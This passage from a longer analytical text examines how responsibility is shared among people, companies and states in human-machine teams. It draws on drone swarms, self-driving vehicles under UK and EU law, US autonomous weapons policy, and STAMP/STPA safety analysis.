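If a patient classed as low risk has a heart attack, the clinician's failure to check may be one of the causes. It would be unfair to blame her for not checking routinely, because she could not have checked everyone. She might still be at fault if this patient had mentioned chest pain, because she would then have had a reason to spend the four minutes on him. Management could have foreseen that the checks would not fit into the timetable, and it had the power to change the timetable.

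### Decisions made long before use

The hospital's timetable was fixed before the clinician saw her first prediction. Military researchers have studied such early decisions, partly because nobody may be able to supervise a weapon once it is in use. In 2020, the United Kingdom submitted a diagram of a weapon's lifecycle to the United Nations' expert group on autonomous weapons, which Boardman and McNeish say is known as the "sunrise" diagram. Its inner layer divides the lifecycle into six stages, the next gives examples of activities at each stage, and a third shows wider influences such as regulation and standards. The diagram is meant to show that many people can affect human control, at different times and to different degrees. Although it does not assign duties to anyone, it is a good source of names for a York map.

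Boardman and McNeish think design and development may affect human involvement more than any other stage, because this is when a project divides the work between people and machine. Opinio Juris' *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026) places some of the crucial decisions even earlier. Organisations choose the system's goals before engineers write any code, then decide how much risk is acceptable and which tasks will remain with people. The philosopher Steven Umbrello, whom Boardman and McNeish cite, argues that control over design is stricter than control during use, since an operator who can intervene may not understand why the system is behaving as it does. His argument is persuasive for matters that a designer settles for every user, such as the length of a warning, but less so for judgements about a particular case, such as whether the vehicles in a convoy are carrying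 soldiers or refugees.

A NATO research team has drafted requirements that make some of these early decisions explicit. Under one, a system must give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, decide and act. Each project has to replace the bracketed words with a measurable value and devise a test for it. If the makers of the self-driving car in the earlier motorway example had written "seven seconds", a car that gave its driver four would have failed the test. The person who chooses the number therefore greatly affects what happens on the road, and a map of duties should include them.

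In 2025, Ariel Conn and Ingvild Bode recommended two tools for settling responsibility at these early stages. One is *A Framework for Human Decision-Making*, from IEEE, the engineering association. It is intended to help people identify the technical considerations behind legal requirements and determine who is responsible and accountable throughout a military system's life.

The other tool is a scale of nine Human Readiness Levels, which rates how ready a system is for people to use. It complements the Technology Readiness Levels that NASA devised in the 1970s to track a technology from basic research to completion. A machine can work well in tests and still be unready for its users. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2022) describes a US Army technology with key functions that were hard to use. Its developers had not fully analysed users' tasks, had set no requirement that a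 person be able to carry it, and had given little thought to users' physical and mental capabilities.

The American National Standards Institute approved the Human Readiness Level scale as a standard in 2021. The US defence act for 2025 required the Department of Defense to review the standard and to report the human readiness of all major development and acquisition programmes, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *2025 NDAA Directs DOD to Report HRL Levels for All Major Programs* (2025). The society had campaigned for this for several years. The department adopted the standard in August 2025, as its research and engineering office reported in *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025).

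While a design is still fairly cheap to change, a low human readiness level gives a project manager evidence that operators will struggle with it. The level does not determine who must act on that evidence. If a technology is nearly finished but scores poorly for human readiness, somebody needs the authority to delay it, and that person may be under pressure to deliver on time.

### Named officers in UK defence

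The UK Ministry of Defence's policy on AI, JSP 936, applies to all defence projects that include AI. In response, every component organisation of the ministry nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The law firm Burges Salmon describes these officers as accountable for carrying out AI ethics and compliance activities in their organisations. Its *Implementing Dependable AI in Defence* adds that an ethical risk assessment determines the level at which a project needs approval.

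The UK Ministry of Defence's policy, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), requires another nominated person in each major organisation to ensure that everyone working with AI has suitable qualifications and experience. This person must also consult the senior officer about training. The arrangement avoids one of the faults in the hospital example, because someone other than the operator must ensure that the operator is competent.

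The ministry describes the policy as in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. It tells organisations that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will comply. This is candid, but an officer may be accountable for meeting standards before the means of meeting them exist. The ministry can easily confirm that every post is filled, but to find out whether the officers have enough ability and authority, it would have to examine cases in which one of them wanted to stop or change a project.

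### Role tables for drone swarms and AI agents

Rescue services and armed forces are developing swarms of drones that one person supervises as a group. Longo offers a simplified role table for such teams, based on the principle that responsibility should match ability and authority:

| Role | Main duties | How others can check |
|---|---|---|
| Interface engineers | Show uncertainty faithfully and make data easy to understand | Design reviews, testing, technical audits |
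| Operator | Monitor the swarm, interpret its output and decide when to intervene | Mission logs, intervention records, reviews after the mission |
| Mission commander | Set lawful objectives and acceptable risks, and authorise deployment | Authorisation procedures, oversight, debriefings |
| Organisation and its management | Provide governance and training, distribute roles, and evaluate the system continuously | Governance boards, compliance reviews, audits |

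The third column is valuable because it pairs each duty with a way to demand an account of it. Unlike the York arrows, the table doesn't show how one role depends on another. In one experiment that Longo cites, a drone's estimate of people's heart rates was off by 14.3 beats a minute overall and failed completely in a third of recordings. An operator, for example, can interpret such readings responsibly only if the engineers' display distinguishes a failed measurement from a normal pulse. The table is also an illustration that no rescue service has tested yet, and its last row gives a whole organisation several large duties without naming anyone to perform them.

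There are methods for assigning duties when organisations use AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps using other software, but there is little evidence of what organisations actually do. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) proposes describing a system by how often people can intervene and how much of its reasoning they can see. Analysts then describe each human role by its authority and how it interacts with the system, and compare every role with the system to find responsibility gaps. With an agent, they would pay particular attention to who monitors its intermediate steps, because a person who sees only the final result may be too late to prevent a harmful action.

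In one example, an imaginary law firm uses an AI program to review contracts. A paralegal must approve each suggested change but cannot trace it to a legal rule or precedent, so she has no way to verify what she approves. A senior lawyer oversees the process but sees even less of how the program reached its suggestions. It is unclear whether the paralegal or the lawyer is accountable for the program's mistakes.

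In a user study, Mao and colleagues compared the method with an established way of deriving software requirements. Experts gave the requirements produced with the method higher average ratings on six of seven quality measures. However, most participants were students, and no company has tried the method on a real project. The study suggests that the method helps people write better requirements, but it does not show whether firms that use agents assign duties well.

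### Whether shared responsibility is diluted

Critics may object that these maps and tables make matters worse. If a dozen people are responsible for a system, each may rely on the others to notice a problem, and each can blame the others after an accident. Someone who knew that she alone was responsible might take more care.

Longo replies that responsibility is already spread out, whether or not anyone writes it down. Merel Ekelhof, who studied military targeting, found that even without autonomous weapons, different people find, track and engage a target and assess the result, and none of them has full control. Putting one person in charge of everything would only hide this division and make her answer for work she could neither see nor do. Realistically, an organisation can either make duties explicit and traceable or leave them vague. Assaad and Hepworth's (2025) definition of responsible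 AI also requires that people's decisions and actions be traceable and accountable throughout a system's lifecycle.

The reply answers one form of the objection, because several people sharing a single vague duty is different from each having a duty of their own. In the hospital, everybody was loosely responsible for the program's accuracy, so nobody compared its predictions with what happened to patients. Once that comparison is the safety officer's job, she cannot assume the developer is doing it, and an auditor can ask her for the results.

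Naming responsible people and keeping records helps less in many-hands cases where everyone acted reasonably. Dennis Thompson proposed creating additional oversight bodies and giving conflicting responsibilities to different people. This helps if the overseers can see how the separate duties affect one another, as the hospital's team did when it followed the arrow from the timetable to the clinician. An overseer who checked only that each box contained a name would have approved the first four rows of the hospital's table.

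Detailed lists can also encourage people to do only what is listed. Porter and colleagues distinguish assigned duties from responsibility as a virtue, which is a voluntary and more open-ended willingness to prevent harm. The ship's operator might have no written duty to alert the other crew once his connection fails, but a responsible person would try. An organisation cannot specify every such act in advance, but it can give people the authority to go beyond their listed tasks and avoid punishing them when they do.

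The organisation that draws the map may also use it to protect itself. Ryan and colleagues want the maps to form part of a safety assurance case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. This record could protect an engineer who did careful work, but it could equally help a hospital that wrote "clinician checks every prediction" and later produced the document in court. The requirement that duties be achievable would expose an unrealistic duty like this, provided that someone other than the hospital's management applies the requirement and the clinicians can explain how long a check really takes.

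## What laws and public policy assign to each party

A hospital can decide which of its staff checks a program's predictions, but legislatures and governments decide when that person commits an offence and who must compensate a patient the program harmed. They have divided responsibility in different ways. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers vehicles that drive themselves. The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk AI in fields such as medicine and employment, and its revised Product Liability Directive determines when manufacturers must pay for harm. The main U.S. policy on weapons that select their own targets is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09.

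| Scheme | Individual | Company or organisation | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Takes over when the car asks, but does not answer for how it drives itself | Answers for how the car drives itself | Authorises vehicles and licenses operators |
| EU AI Act | Oversees the system, but has no duties of her own under the Act | The provider makes oversight possible, and the deployer appoints capable overseers | Supervises and fines companies |
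| EU Product Liability Directive | May claim if injured | The manufacturer pays for harm from defects, even without fault | Courts can order companies to disclose evidence |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators use weapons with appropriate care | Military departments design, test and train | Senior officials approve certain weapons |

### The UK's user-in-charge

The British scheme applies only to vehicles that pass a "self-driving test". The vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. It travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it, ready to step in at once. A Tesla on Autopilot would fail because its driver has to watch the road, so the driver keeps all the ordinary responsibilities of driving. The result also depends on place and circumstances, so a car might pass on motorways and fail in towns. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act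 2024* explains that each authorisation must specify where the feature passes, how people switch it on and off, and whether it needs a "user-in-charge".

Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), defines the user-in-charge as someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it, while an authorised feature is engaged. She is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. She remains responsible for keeping it roadworthy and maintained and for taking over when notified, according to PACTS's *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024). Her immunity does not cover her own condition or qualifications, so prosecutors could still charge her with being drunk or unlicensed. It also excludes unpaid tolls, illegal parking once she has left the car, and use outside the authorised conditions after deliberate tampering.

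Responsibility for the driving passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* notes that every authorised vehicle must have one and that a public register will identify it. The company does not become the driver in criminal law. If the car runs a red light, nobody gets penalty points, but the regulator can require changes, fine the company or withdraw the authorisation. It is a crime to withhold safety information from the regulator or to provide false safety information.

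Some vehicles, such as a delivery van that travels empty, will have no user-in-charge. Such a vehicle must have a licensed operator to oversee the journey, as well as a self-driving entity. Anyone who uses a vehicle with neither licensed oversight nor a person in a position to control it risks two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone.

The user-in-charge immunity would not cover the woman who swerved into a cyclist while steering remotely from her control room, because a user-in-charge has to be in the vehicle. A court would instead apply ordinary driving law and compare her with a careful and competent driver. With a second's notice, she would probably meet that standard, but Part 2 gives her no specific protection in an emergency that the van created.

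### The transition demand

When the car needs the user-in-charge to drive, it issues a transition demand, which gives her a set period to take control. The authorisation must ensure that she can perceive the demand and has long enough to prepare and take over. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime and be able to respond safely if she does not take over. These requirements nearly satisfy the rule that responsibility should not exceed ability, because she loses her immunity only after the time she is assumed to need to take control.

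| Moment | Position of the user-in-charge |
|---|---|
| The car is driving itself | Immune for how it drives |
| The demand has sounded and the period is running | Still immune |
| She takes over in time, but the car has already created a danger that leads to a crash | Immune, unless her own driving falls below that of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances |
| The period ends and she has not taken over | Immunity ends, and the law judges her as a driver who behaved as she did |
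| The period ends and the car fails to cope safely, in breach of its authorisation | Still immune for what results from that failure |

The rule in the third row protects someone who takes the wheel moments before a collision and makes an understandable mistake. The rule in the fourth is less harsh than it first appears, because the Act does not attribute the car's behaviour to a user who did not cause it. A court would consider what the user did or failed to do.

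The burden of proof is less favourable to her. To claim immunity, she must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the period had not ended. If she relies on the last row, she needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Either way, much of the evidence will be in the car's records, and she may need the company's help to obtain and interpret them.

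The Act does not set a minimum number of seconds so, as with NATO's draft requirement, much depends on who chooses the figure.

### Progress towards commencement

The Act received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, but nobody in Britain can yet be a user-in-charge, because no vehicle can be authorised until the main scheme starts. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation. A consultation on ten draft safety principles closed on 9 September 2026. The principles are meant to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

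Much of the detail will come in secondary legislation. Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport opened consultation on developing automated vehicles regulatory framework* describes a consultation that ran from December 2025 to March 2026, whose topics included requirements for users-in-charge, operator licensing, and insurance.

Some parts of the Act take effect before the rest. Rules against tampering with a vehicle's self-driving equipment and fitting unsuitable software came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Permits for automated passenger services followed on 15 May, under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* reports that restrictions on marketing terms will apply from 7 January 2027. These restrictions matter because a driver who believes her car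 drives itself, when in law she is still driving it, has responsibilities she doesn't know about.

### Providers, deployers and overseers in the EU

The AI Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. In the hospital's diabetes program, the developer is the provider, the hospital is the deployer, and the clinician who reviews the predictions is the human overseer.

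Under Article 16, the provider must ensure that a high-risk system meets the Act's technical requirements. This includes running a quality management system, keeping documentation, having the system assessed before supplying it, and correcting it if it falls short. One of the requirements, in Article 14, is that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The clinician must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its recommendations, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The provider builds some of these safeguards into the system and specifies others for the deployer to put in place.

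Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This is close to Flemisch's rule, because it requires an organisation to provide ability and authority along with the task. A hospital that told its clinician to check every prediction but left no time for it in her appointments would struggle to argue that she had the necessary support. But no court has yet interpreted the phrase, and Article 26 does not mention time. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

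Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. If the hospital adapted the program for children, the hospital rather than the developer would therefore be responsible for testing it on them.

Companies that breach Article 16 or 26 of the EU AI Act risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. An employee who oversees a system has no duties of her own under these articles and faces no fine for a lapse, although she may still be liable under malpractice law. This division fits cases where an organisation gave someone an impossible task. It fits less well if she had the time and training to check a prediction but did not do so, because the Act then leaves her conduct to her employer and national law.

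Article 14 is also easier to comply with formally than in clinical practice. A provider can explain automation bias in its instructions, but a clinician who has read them may still stop checking carefully after a hundred correct predictions. Ben Green's findings on oversight policies give good reason to doubt that awareness of the bias is enough.

### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

The EU postponed these duties before most of them took effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its preamble explains that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The new dates depend on the kind of system:

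| Kind of system | Examples | When Articles 14, 16 and 26 apply |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields | Scoring job applicants, emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws | Many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in other regulated products | Cars, aircraft, machinery | Mostly not directly, because sector laws will include corresponding requirements |

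The delay is 16 months for stand-alone systems and a year for products such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms both delays and describes a grace period for systems already in use. Broadly, an older system is exempt from the high-risk rules until someone significantly changes its design, though public authorities have a final deadline. A hospital could therefore keep using an old program for years without the protection that Article 26 would give its clinicians.

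The last row of the table matters for human-machine teams because it includes most of the transport examples. The sector laws will have to reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, which include the requirement to design for human oversight. Article 26 is outside that range, so carmakers may have to make oversight possible without the AI Act requiring haulage firms to staff it properly. The Omnibus added machinery to this group. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the requirements for high-risk AI will now apply to machinery through the machinery regulation, along with some provider duties, such as quality management.

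The Omnibus also weakened an existing duty. Providers and deployers had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to use it, but now they must take measures to help staff develop that understanding, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains. The EU reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones. An employer can now comply by offering a course, without checking whether anyone learned enough to question the machine.

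### Paying for defective products

Regulators are the main enforcers of the AI Act, and their fines do not compensate victims. To provide for compensation, the EU has revised its Product Liability Directive. The revised version covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers older ones.

Under the revised directive, a manufacturer must pay for death, injury and certain other losses caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Courts can consider foreseeable misuse and whether a product keeps learning after its sale. A manufacturer may also be liable for a defect that arises later from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the software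 is still under the manufacturer's control.

Claimants normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Someone outside the company would find it close to impossible to explain a neural network's mistake, so the directive lets courts order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company may rebut these presumptions.

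In 2022 the European Commission published a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sued over someone's fault in using or supplying AI. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, a presumption that the defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

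The withdrawal leaves deployers in a better position than manufacturers. Suppose the diabetes program works as designed, but the hospital uses it on patients for whom the program's instructions say it is unsuitable. An injured patient has no product liability claim if the program was not defective. He must sue the hospital under national law, which may require him to prove the hospital's fault without the help the proposal would have given him.

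### One failed handover in two legal systems

In a hypothetical crash in 2028, a car gives its driver four seconds to take over when she needs seven. She has been reading, as the manual allows. The four seconds pass, the car neither steers away nor stops, and it injures a worker in a closed lane. This example assumes that the British scheme is in force by then and that the car reached the market that year.

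In Britain, the driver's legal position depends on how much notice the authorisation required the car to give her. If it required at least seven seconds, the car's demand did not comply, so her immunity never ended. If the regulator had approved four seconds, her immunity would have ended before the collision. She could then argue that the crash happened because the car failed to cope safely when she did not respond. If that failure breached the authorisation, she would keep her immunity. The self-driving entity would have to answer to the regulator in either case, but if the regulator had approved four seconds, it would also have helped to cause the problem.

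The worker could receive compensation before this argument ends. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer pays people the car injures while driving itself, and may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. If the driver was at fault, her compulsory insurance covers the worker's claim.

In the EU, European and national law each assign some of the responsibility. The AI Act's duties for providers and deployers do not apply directly to cars, and someone driving for private purposes is not a deployer in any case. Drivers' duties come from national traffic law. Germany's Road Traffic Act lets drivers turn their attention away while an approved automated system is driving, but they must take over without undue delay when the system signals them to. A driver's lawyer would argue that a delay is not undue if nobody could have responded faster.

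| Question | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| May prosecutors charge the driver? | Not if the demand was too short for the authorisation, or the crash resulted from an unlawful failure to cope | Only if she broke her own duties, such as taking over without undue delay |
| Who compensates the worker first? | The insurer | Usually the insurer, because the car's keeper is liable without fault |
| Who answers for the short warning? | The self-driving entity, to the regulator, and perhaps the manufacturer, to the insurer | The manufacturer, to approval authorities and, if the car is defective, to the worker |

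The Product Liability Directive would strengthen the worker's claim against the manufacturer. A car that lets its driver read but gives her too little time to respond is plausibly defective. The driver's mistake would not reduce what the manufacturer owes the worker, though the manufacturer might later seek a contribution from her. In *Benavides*, by contrast, Tesla's share of the compensation matched its share of the blame. If the driver herself had been hurt, her carelessness could reduce what she received.

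### Whether companies should carry the liability

The best reason to move liability to companies is that they control more of what causes the harm, such as the length of the warning. The legal economist Guido Calabresi argued that accident costs should generally fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, which here is the manufacturer. A manufacturer can also spread the cost over many sales, and it has the data to work out what went wrong.

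A legislature can protect victims without first deciding whom to hold liable, which weakens the case for using liability to compensate them. In Britain, the insurer pays the injured worker before anyone has shown that the manufacturer did something wrong. Insurance can also cover accidents in which nobody made a mistake, whereas product liability requires a defect. But if insurers can rarely recover money from manufacturers, drivers pay through their premiums, and manufacturers have less reason to improve the car.

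Companies object that strict liability makes them pay even when they were careful, which may raise prices or keep useful products off the market. This objection is stronger than Tesla's similar one about withdrawing safety features, because reasonable care is no defence to strict liability. But the claimant must still prove a defect, and the directive generally excuses a manufacturer if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed it. Some EU countries may remove that excuse. A small developer could still struggle to pay for disclosure and insurance, even if it usually won its cases.

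Another objection is that protected users will become careless. The British scheme addresses this by moving responsibility for the driving away from users but still requiring them to respond when the car demands that they take over. But because responsibility can return to the user a few seconds after a demand, a company might make its cars issue demands too readily to pass risk back to drivers. The minimum conditions for a demand limit this tactic but do not prevent it, since a car could issue many demands that each allowed enough time, and a user who answered all of them would do much of the difficult driving.

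The SAFE AI Act, a US discussion draft, would move liability towards AI developers by holding them responsible for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It is not law, and it had one Republican backer when Transformer described it in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

### US policy on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is internal policy that assigns duties within a single government department, so it does not have to divide compensation between users and companies. It gives victims no claim. It does not directly cover contractors, though the department can pass requirements on to them through contracts.

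The January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The policy requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. The word "appropriate" lets the department require different amounts of control over a system that shoots down missiles and one that hunts vehicles, but it also makes a breach harder to establish.

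The military departments, such as the Army, have most of the duties during development. They must arrange legal reviews and test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat it. The interface must show trained operators the system's status and how to switch functions on and off. The department that owns the weapon must certify that its operators have been trained to exercise judgement. These duties come before the operator's own, as the ability rule recommends.

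Commanders then have to use the weapon with appropriate care, in accordance with the law of war, and in a way that fits its design, testing and approval and the operators' training. For example, if a weapon was approved for attacking tanks in open desert, using it in a city could fall outside that approval, so the commander would need a new review first.

Senior officials review an autonomous weapon twice unless an exemption applies. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. They check that the design allows for human judgement and that the weapon will stop or request further instructions if it cannot keep within its limits of time and place. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the under secretary for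 research and engineering in the second review. The reviewers then look for evidence that the interface, training and safeguards work.

The exemptions include human-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. A larger exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Software may find, identify and prioritise targets without a senior review, provided the operator keeps control of the selection.

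This assumes that a person who selects a target from a machine's list is really exercising judgement. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not ensure control, because AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would be sensible, because an operator who has seconds to approve each target may have no more influence than one who supervises an autonomous weapon.

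The 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June, the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and annual reviews after that. A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would reduce the risks of a rapid revision if it shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement.

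The memorandum also holds commanders at every level personally accountable for ensuring that AI does not censor speech, embed ideological bias or enable unauthorised surveillance, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Commanders can refuse to order unlawful surveillance, but they are much less able to find ideological bias in a model that a contractor trained. Unless they are given test results and the power to reject the model, they are accountable for bias they cannot reliably detect or prevent.

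## Safety control structures from regulator to operator

A commander can check a contractor's model for bias only if someone gives her the test results, which may happen only if the contract requires the contractor to release them. In most human-machine teams, duties at different levels depend on one another in this way, but a law or job description usually covers only one level. Some safety engineers therefore diagram all the levels, from the legislature to the machine, and look for places where control could fail.

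### Rasmussen's levels

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen drew the control of a dangerous activity as a stack of levels, with government at the top, followed by regulators and industry associations, the company, its management, its staff and the work. Laws, plans and instructions pass down the stack and limit what the next level may do. The people at each level need reports and observations from below to know whether those limits are working.

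Rasmussen observed that different disciplines study different levels of the system. Lawyers and political scientists study the top, psychologists the operator and engineers the machinery, so they can easily miss how one level affects another. He also thought that ordinary pressures push work towards the limits of safe operation. Managers try to cut costs and staff try to save effort, so practice can gradually move a long way towards those limits without anyone deciding to take a risk. One of his examples was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving harbour with its bow doors open. Different people had made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the timetable and the loading, and none of them could see how those decisions would combine.

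### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, built on Rasmussen's work in an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats an accident as a loss of control. A hazardous system has safety constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor or a minimum distance between cars, and accidents happen when these constraints are not enforced. Older methods treat an accident as a chain in which one failure, mechanical or human, leads to the next, so engineers who use them try to make each part more reliable or to put barriers between the links.

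Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, says that a controller needs a goal, the power to affect the process, a model of the process and a way to observe it. The model may be a driver's beliefs about the road or a set of variables in a program. It can be wrong from the start because of poor training or faulty software, or become wrong because feedback is late, missing or incorrect. The woman who supervised the delivery van had a goal and working controls, but she could not observe the cyclist, so in her model the next lane was empty. The last three conditions cover much of what Flemisch and colleagues call ability.

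A controller can also be a company or a regulator. A safety control structure is a diagram of all these controllers, in which downward lines show the constraints each one imposes and upward lines show the feedback it receives. Leveson's example has two branches, one for developing a system and one for operating it. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) adds three management terms to the control loop. Responsibility belongs to the controller, authority consists of the control actions assigned to it, and accountability works at least partly through feedback.

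Her main example is a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst pellets inside and produced gas. An automatic protection system then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare. This trapped the gas and the reactor burst, even though the system worked as its designers intended and no other safety device failed.

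The operators had kept adding heat, but failures higher in the control structure also contributed to the accident. Nobody had trained the operators in starting up the plant, and their display did not show how fast the temperature was rising. They had written the work instructions themselves, without review by safety experts. Earlier tests had shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but its composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. Similar incidents had already occurred at other Shell sites. Government inspectors, partly for lack of resources, mainly confirmed that the company had the right procedures on paper. The operators and designers both wrongly believed that a runaway reaction was impossible, so replacing the operators would have changed little.

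### The steps of STPA

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies these ideas before an accident. The analysts first agree with the system's owners and users on which losses to prevent and which hazardous states could lead to them. They then draw the control structure and work out when each of its control actions would be unsafe. Lastly, they look for scenarios that could cause each unsafe action and turn these into requirements for design, training or management.

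A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The table applies them to the van's remote operator, whose control action is to steer around a stationary car.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not provided when needed | She does not steer, and the van hits the car |
| Provided when it creates a hazard | She steers into a lane with a cyclist in it |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | She steers when the van can no longer miss the car |
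| Stopped too soon or applied too long | She straightens the wheel before the van is past the car |

In the last step, the analysts might find that she steers into the cyclist because the cameras do not cover the next lane, or because the van's signal leaves her no time to look. Each scenario calls for a different remedy. The same four headings apply to the levels of control above her. For example, her employer takes an unsafe control action if it assigns her six vans when she can safely watch two.

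*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) gives an example in which software proposes plans for a fleet of drones and an operator has to approve them. She can approve a plan too late, when it no longer serves the mission, because the software revises its proposals so often that she is always reviewing a new one. She reads carefully and the software produces up-to-date plans, so a search for broken parts or careless people would find nothing.

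### Several controllers at once

Standard STPA considers one controller's action at a time, which is awkward for a team in which either member may act. Kopeikin (2024), in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, a doctoral thesis that Leveson supervised, extends the method to combinations of actions and calls the result STPA-Teaming. The procedure looks for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches of authority. Invented cases with the van show how these might look:

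| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Gap | The van's software has passed control to the operator, but her screen says the van is driving itself, so neither brakes |
| Overlap | Both steer, in opposite directions |
| Transfer | The van stops steering a second before she starts |
| Mismatch | She has to avoid obstacles, but only the software may brake |

Flemisch and colleagues call this kind of gap a control deficit. The number of cases to consider grows quickly with the number of controllers and actions. Two controllers with two possible actions give 2⁴ = 16 combinations, because each controller may provide or withhold each action. Three controllers with three actions give 2⁹ = 512, even without counting the order in which the actions start and stop. Kopeikin therefore wrote an algorithm that handles combinations at a more abstract level and automates part of the search.

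To explain how unsafe combinations arise, the analyst considers nine features of teamwork, such as whether members have compatible models of the situation, share authority, or can join and leave during the task. Kopeikin and colleagues looked for these features in 101 interactions described in the aerospace literature. Systems not yet in service had more complex interactions than those already in use. The researchers caution that the sample does not represent all systems, but it suggests that designers are planning teams more complicated than any they have experience operating.

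Kopeikin tried the method on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Kopeikin invented the method and would probably have found something new by re-examining the system with any method. A stronger test would give fresh teams the same system and the same number of hours, with one team using ordinary STPA instead of Kopeikin's method, and then compare how many of each team's new findings engineers thought worth acting on.

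### Referring decisions upwards

STPA-Teaming finds places where authority is unclear. In *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022), Tony Gillespie, an engineer at University College London, proposes an architecture meant to keep authority clear from the start. It adapts a design that engineers created for military command structures. The human team leader is at the first level and the interface is at the second. A program at the third level divides up the work, the fourth level manages individual tasks, and the fifth holds resources such as robots, computers and staff. Each unit reports to exactly one unit above it.

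Every unit has an "authorised power", the range of actions it may take without referring to its superior. It predicts the consequences of several plans, ranks the plans and selects the highest-ranked one within its power. If none is, it enters a fail-safe mode and informs the unit above, which can issue new instructions or pass the problem further up. A unit may contain machine learning, but the learned solution is only one of the options and is subject to the same limit. This partly answers Matthias's worry about machines whose behaviour nobody can predict, because the designer only has to restrict what a unit may do, not predict what it will choose.

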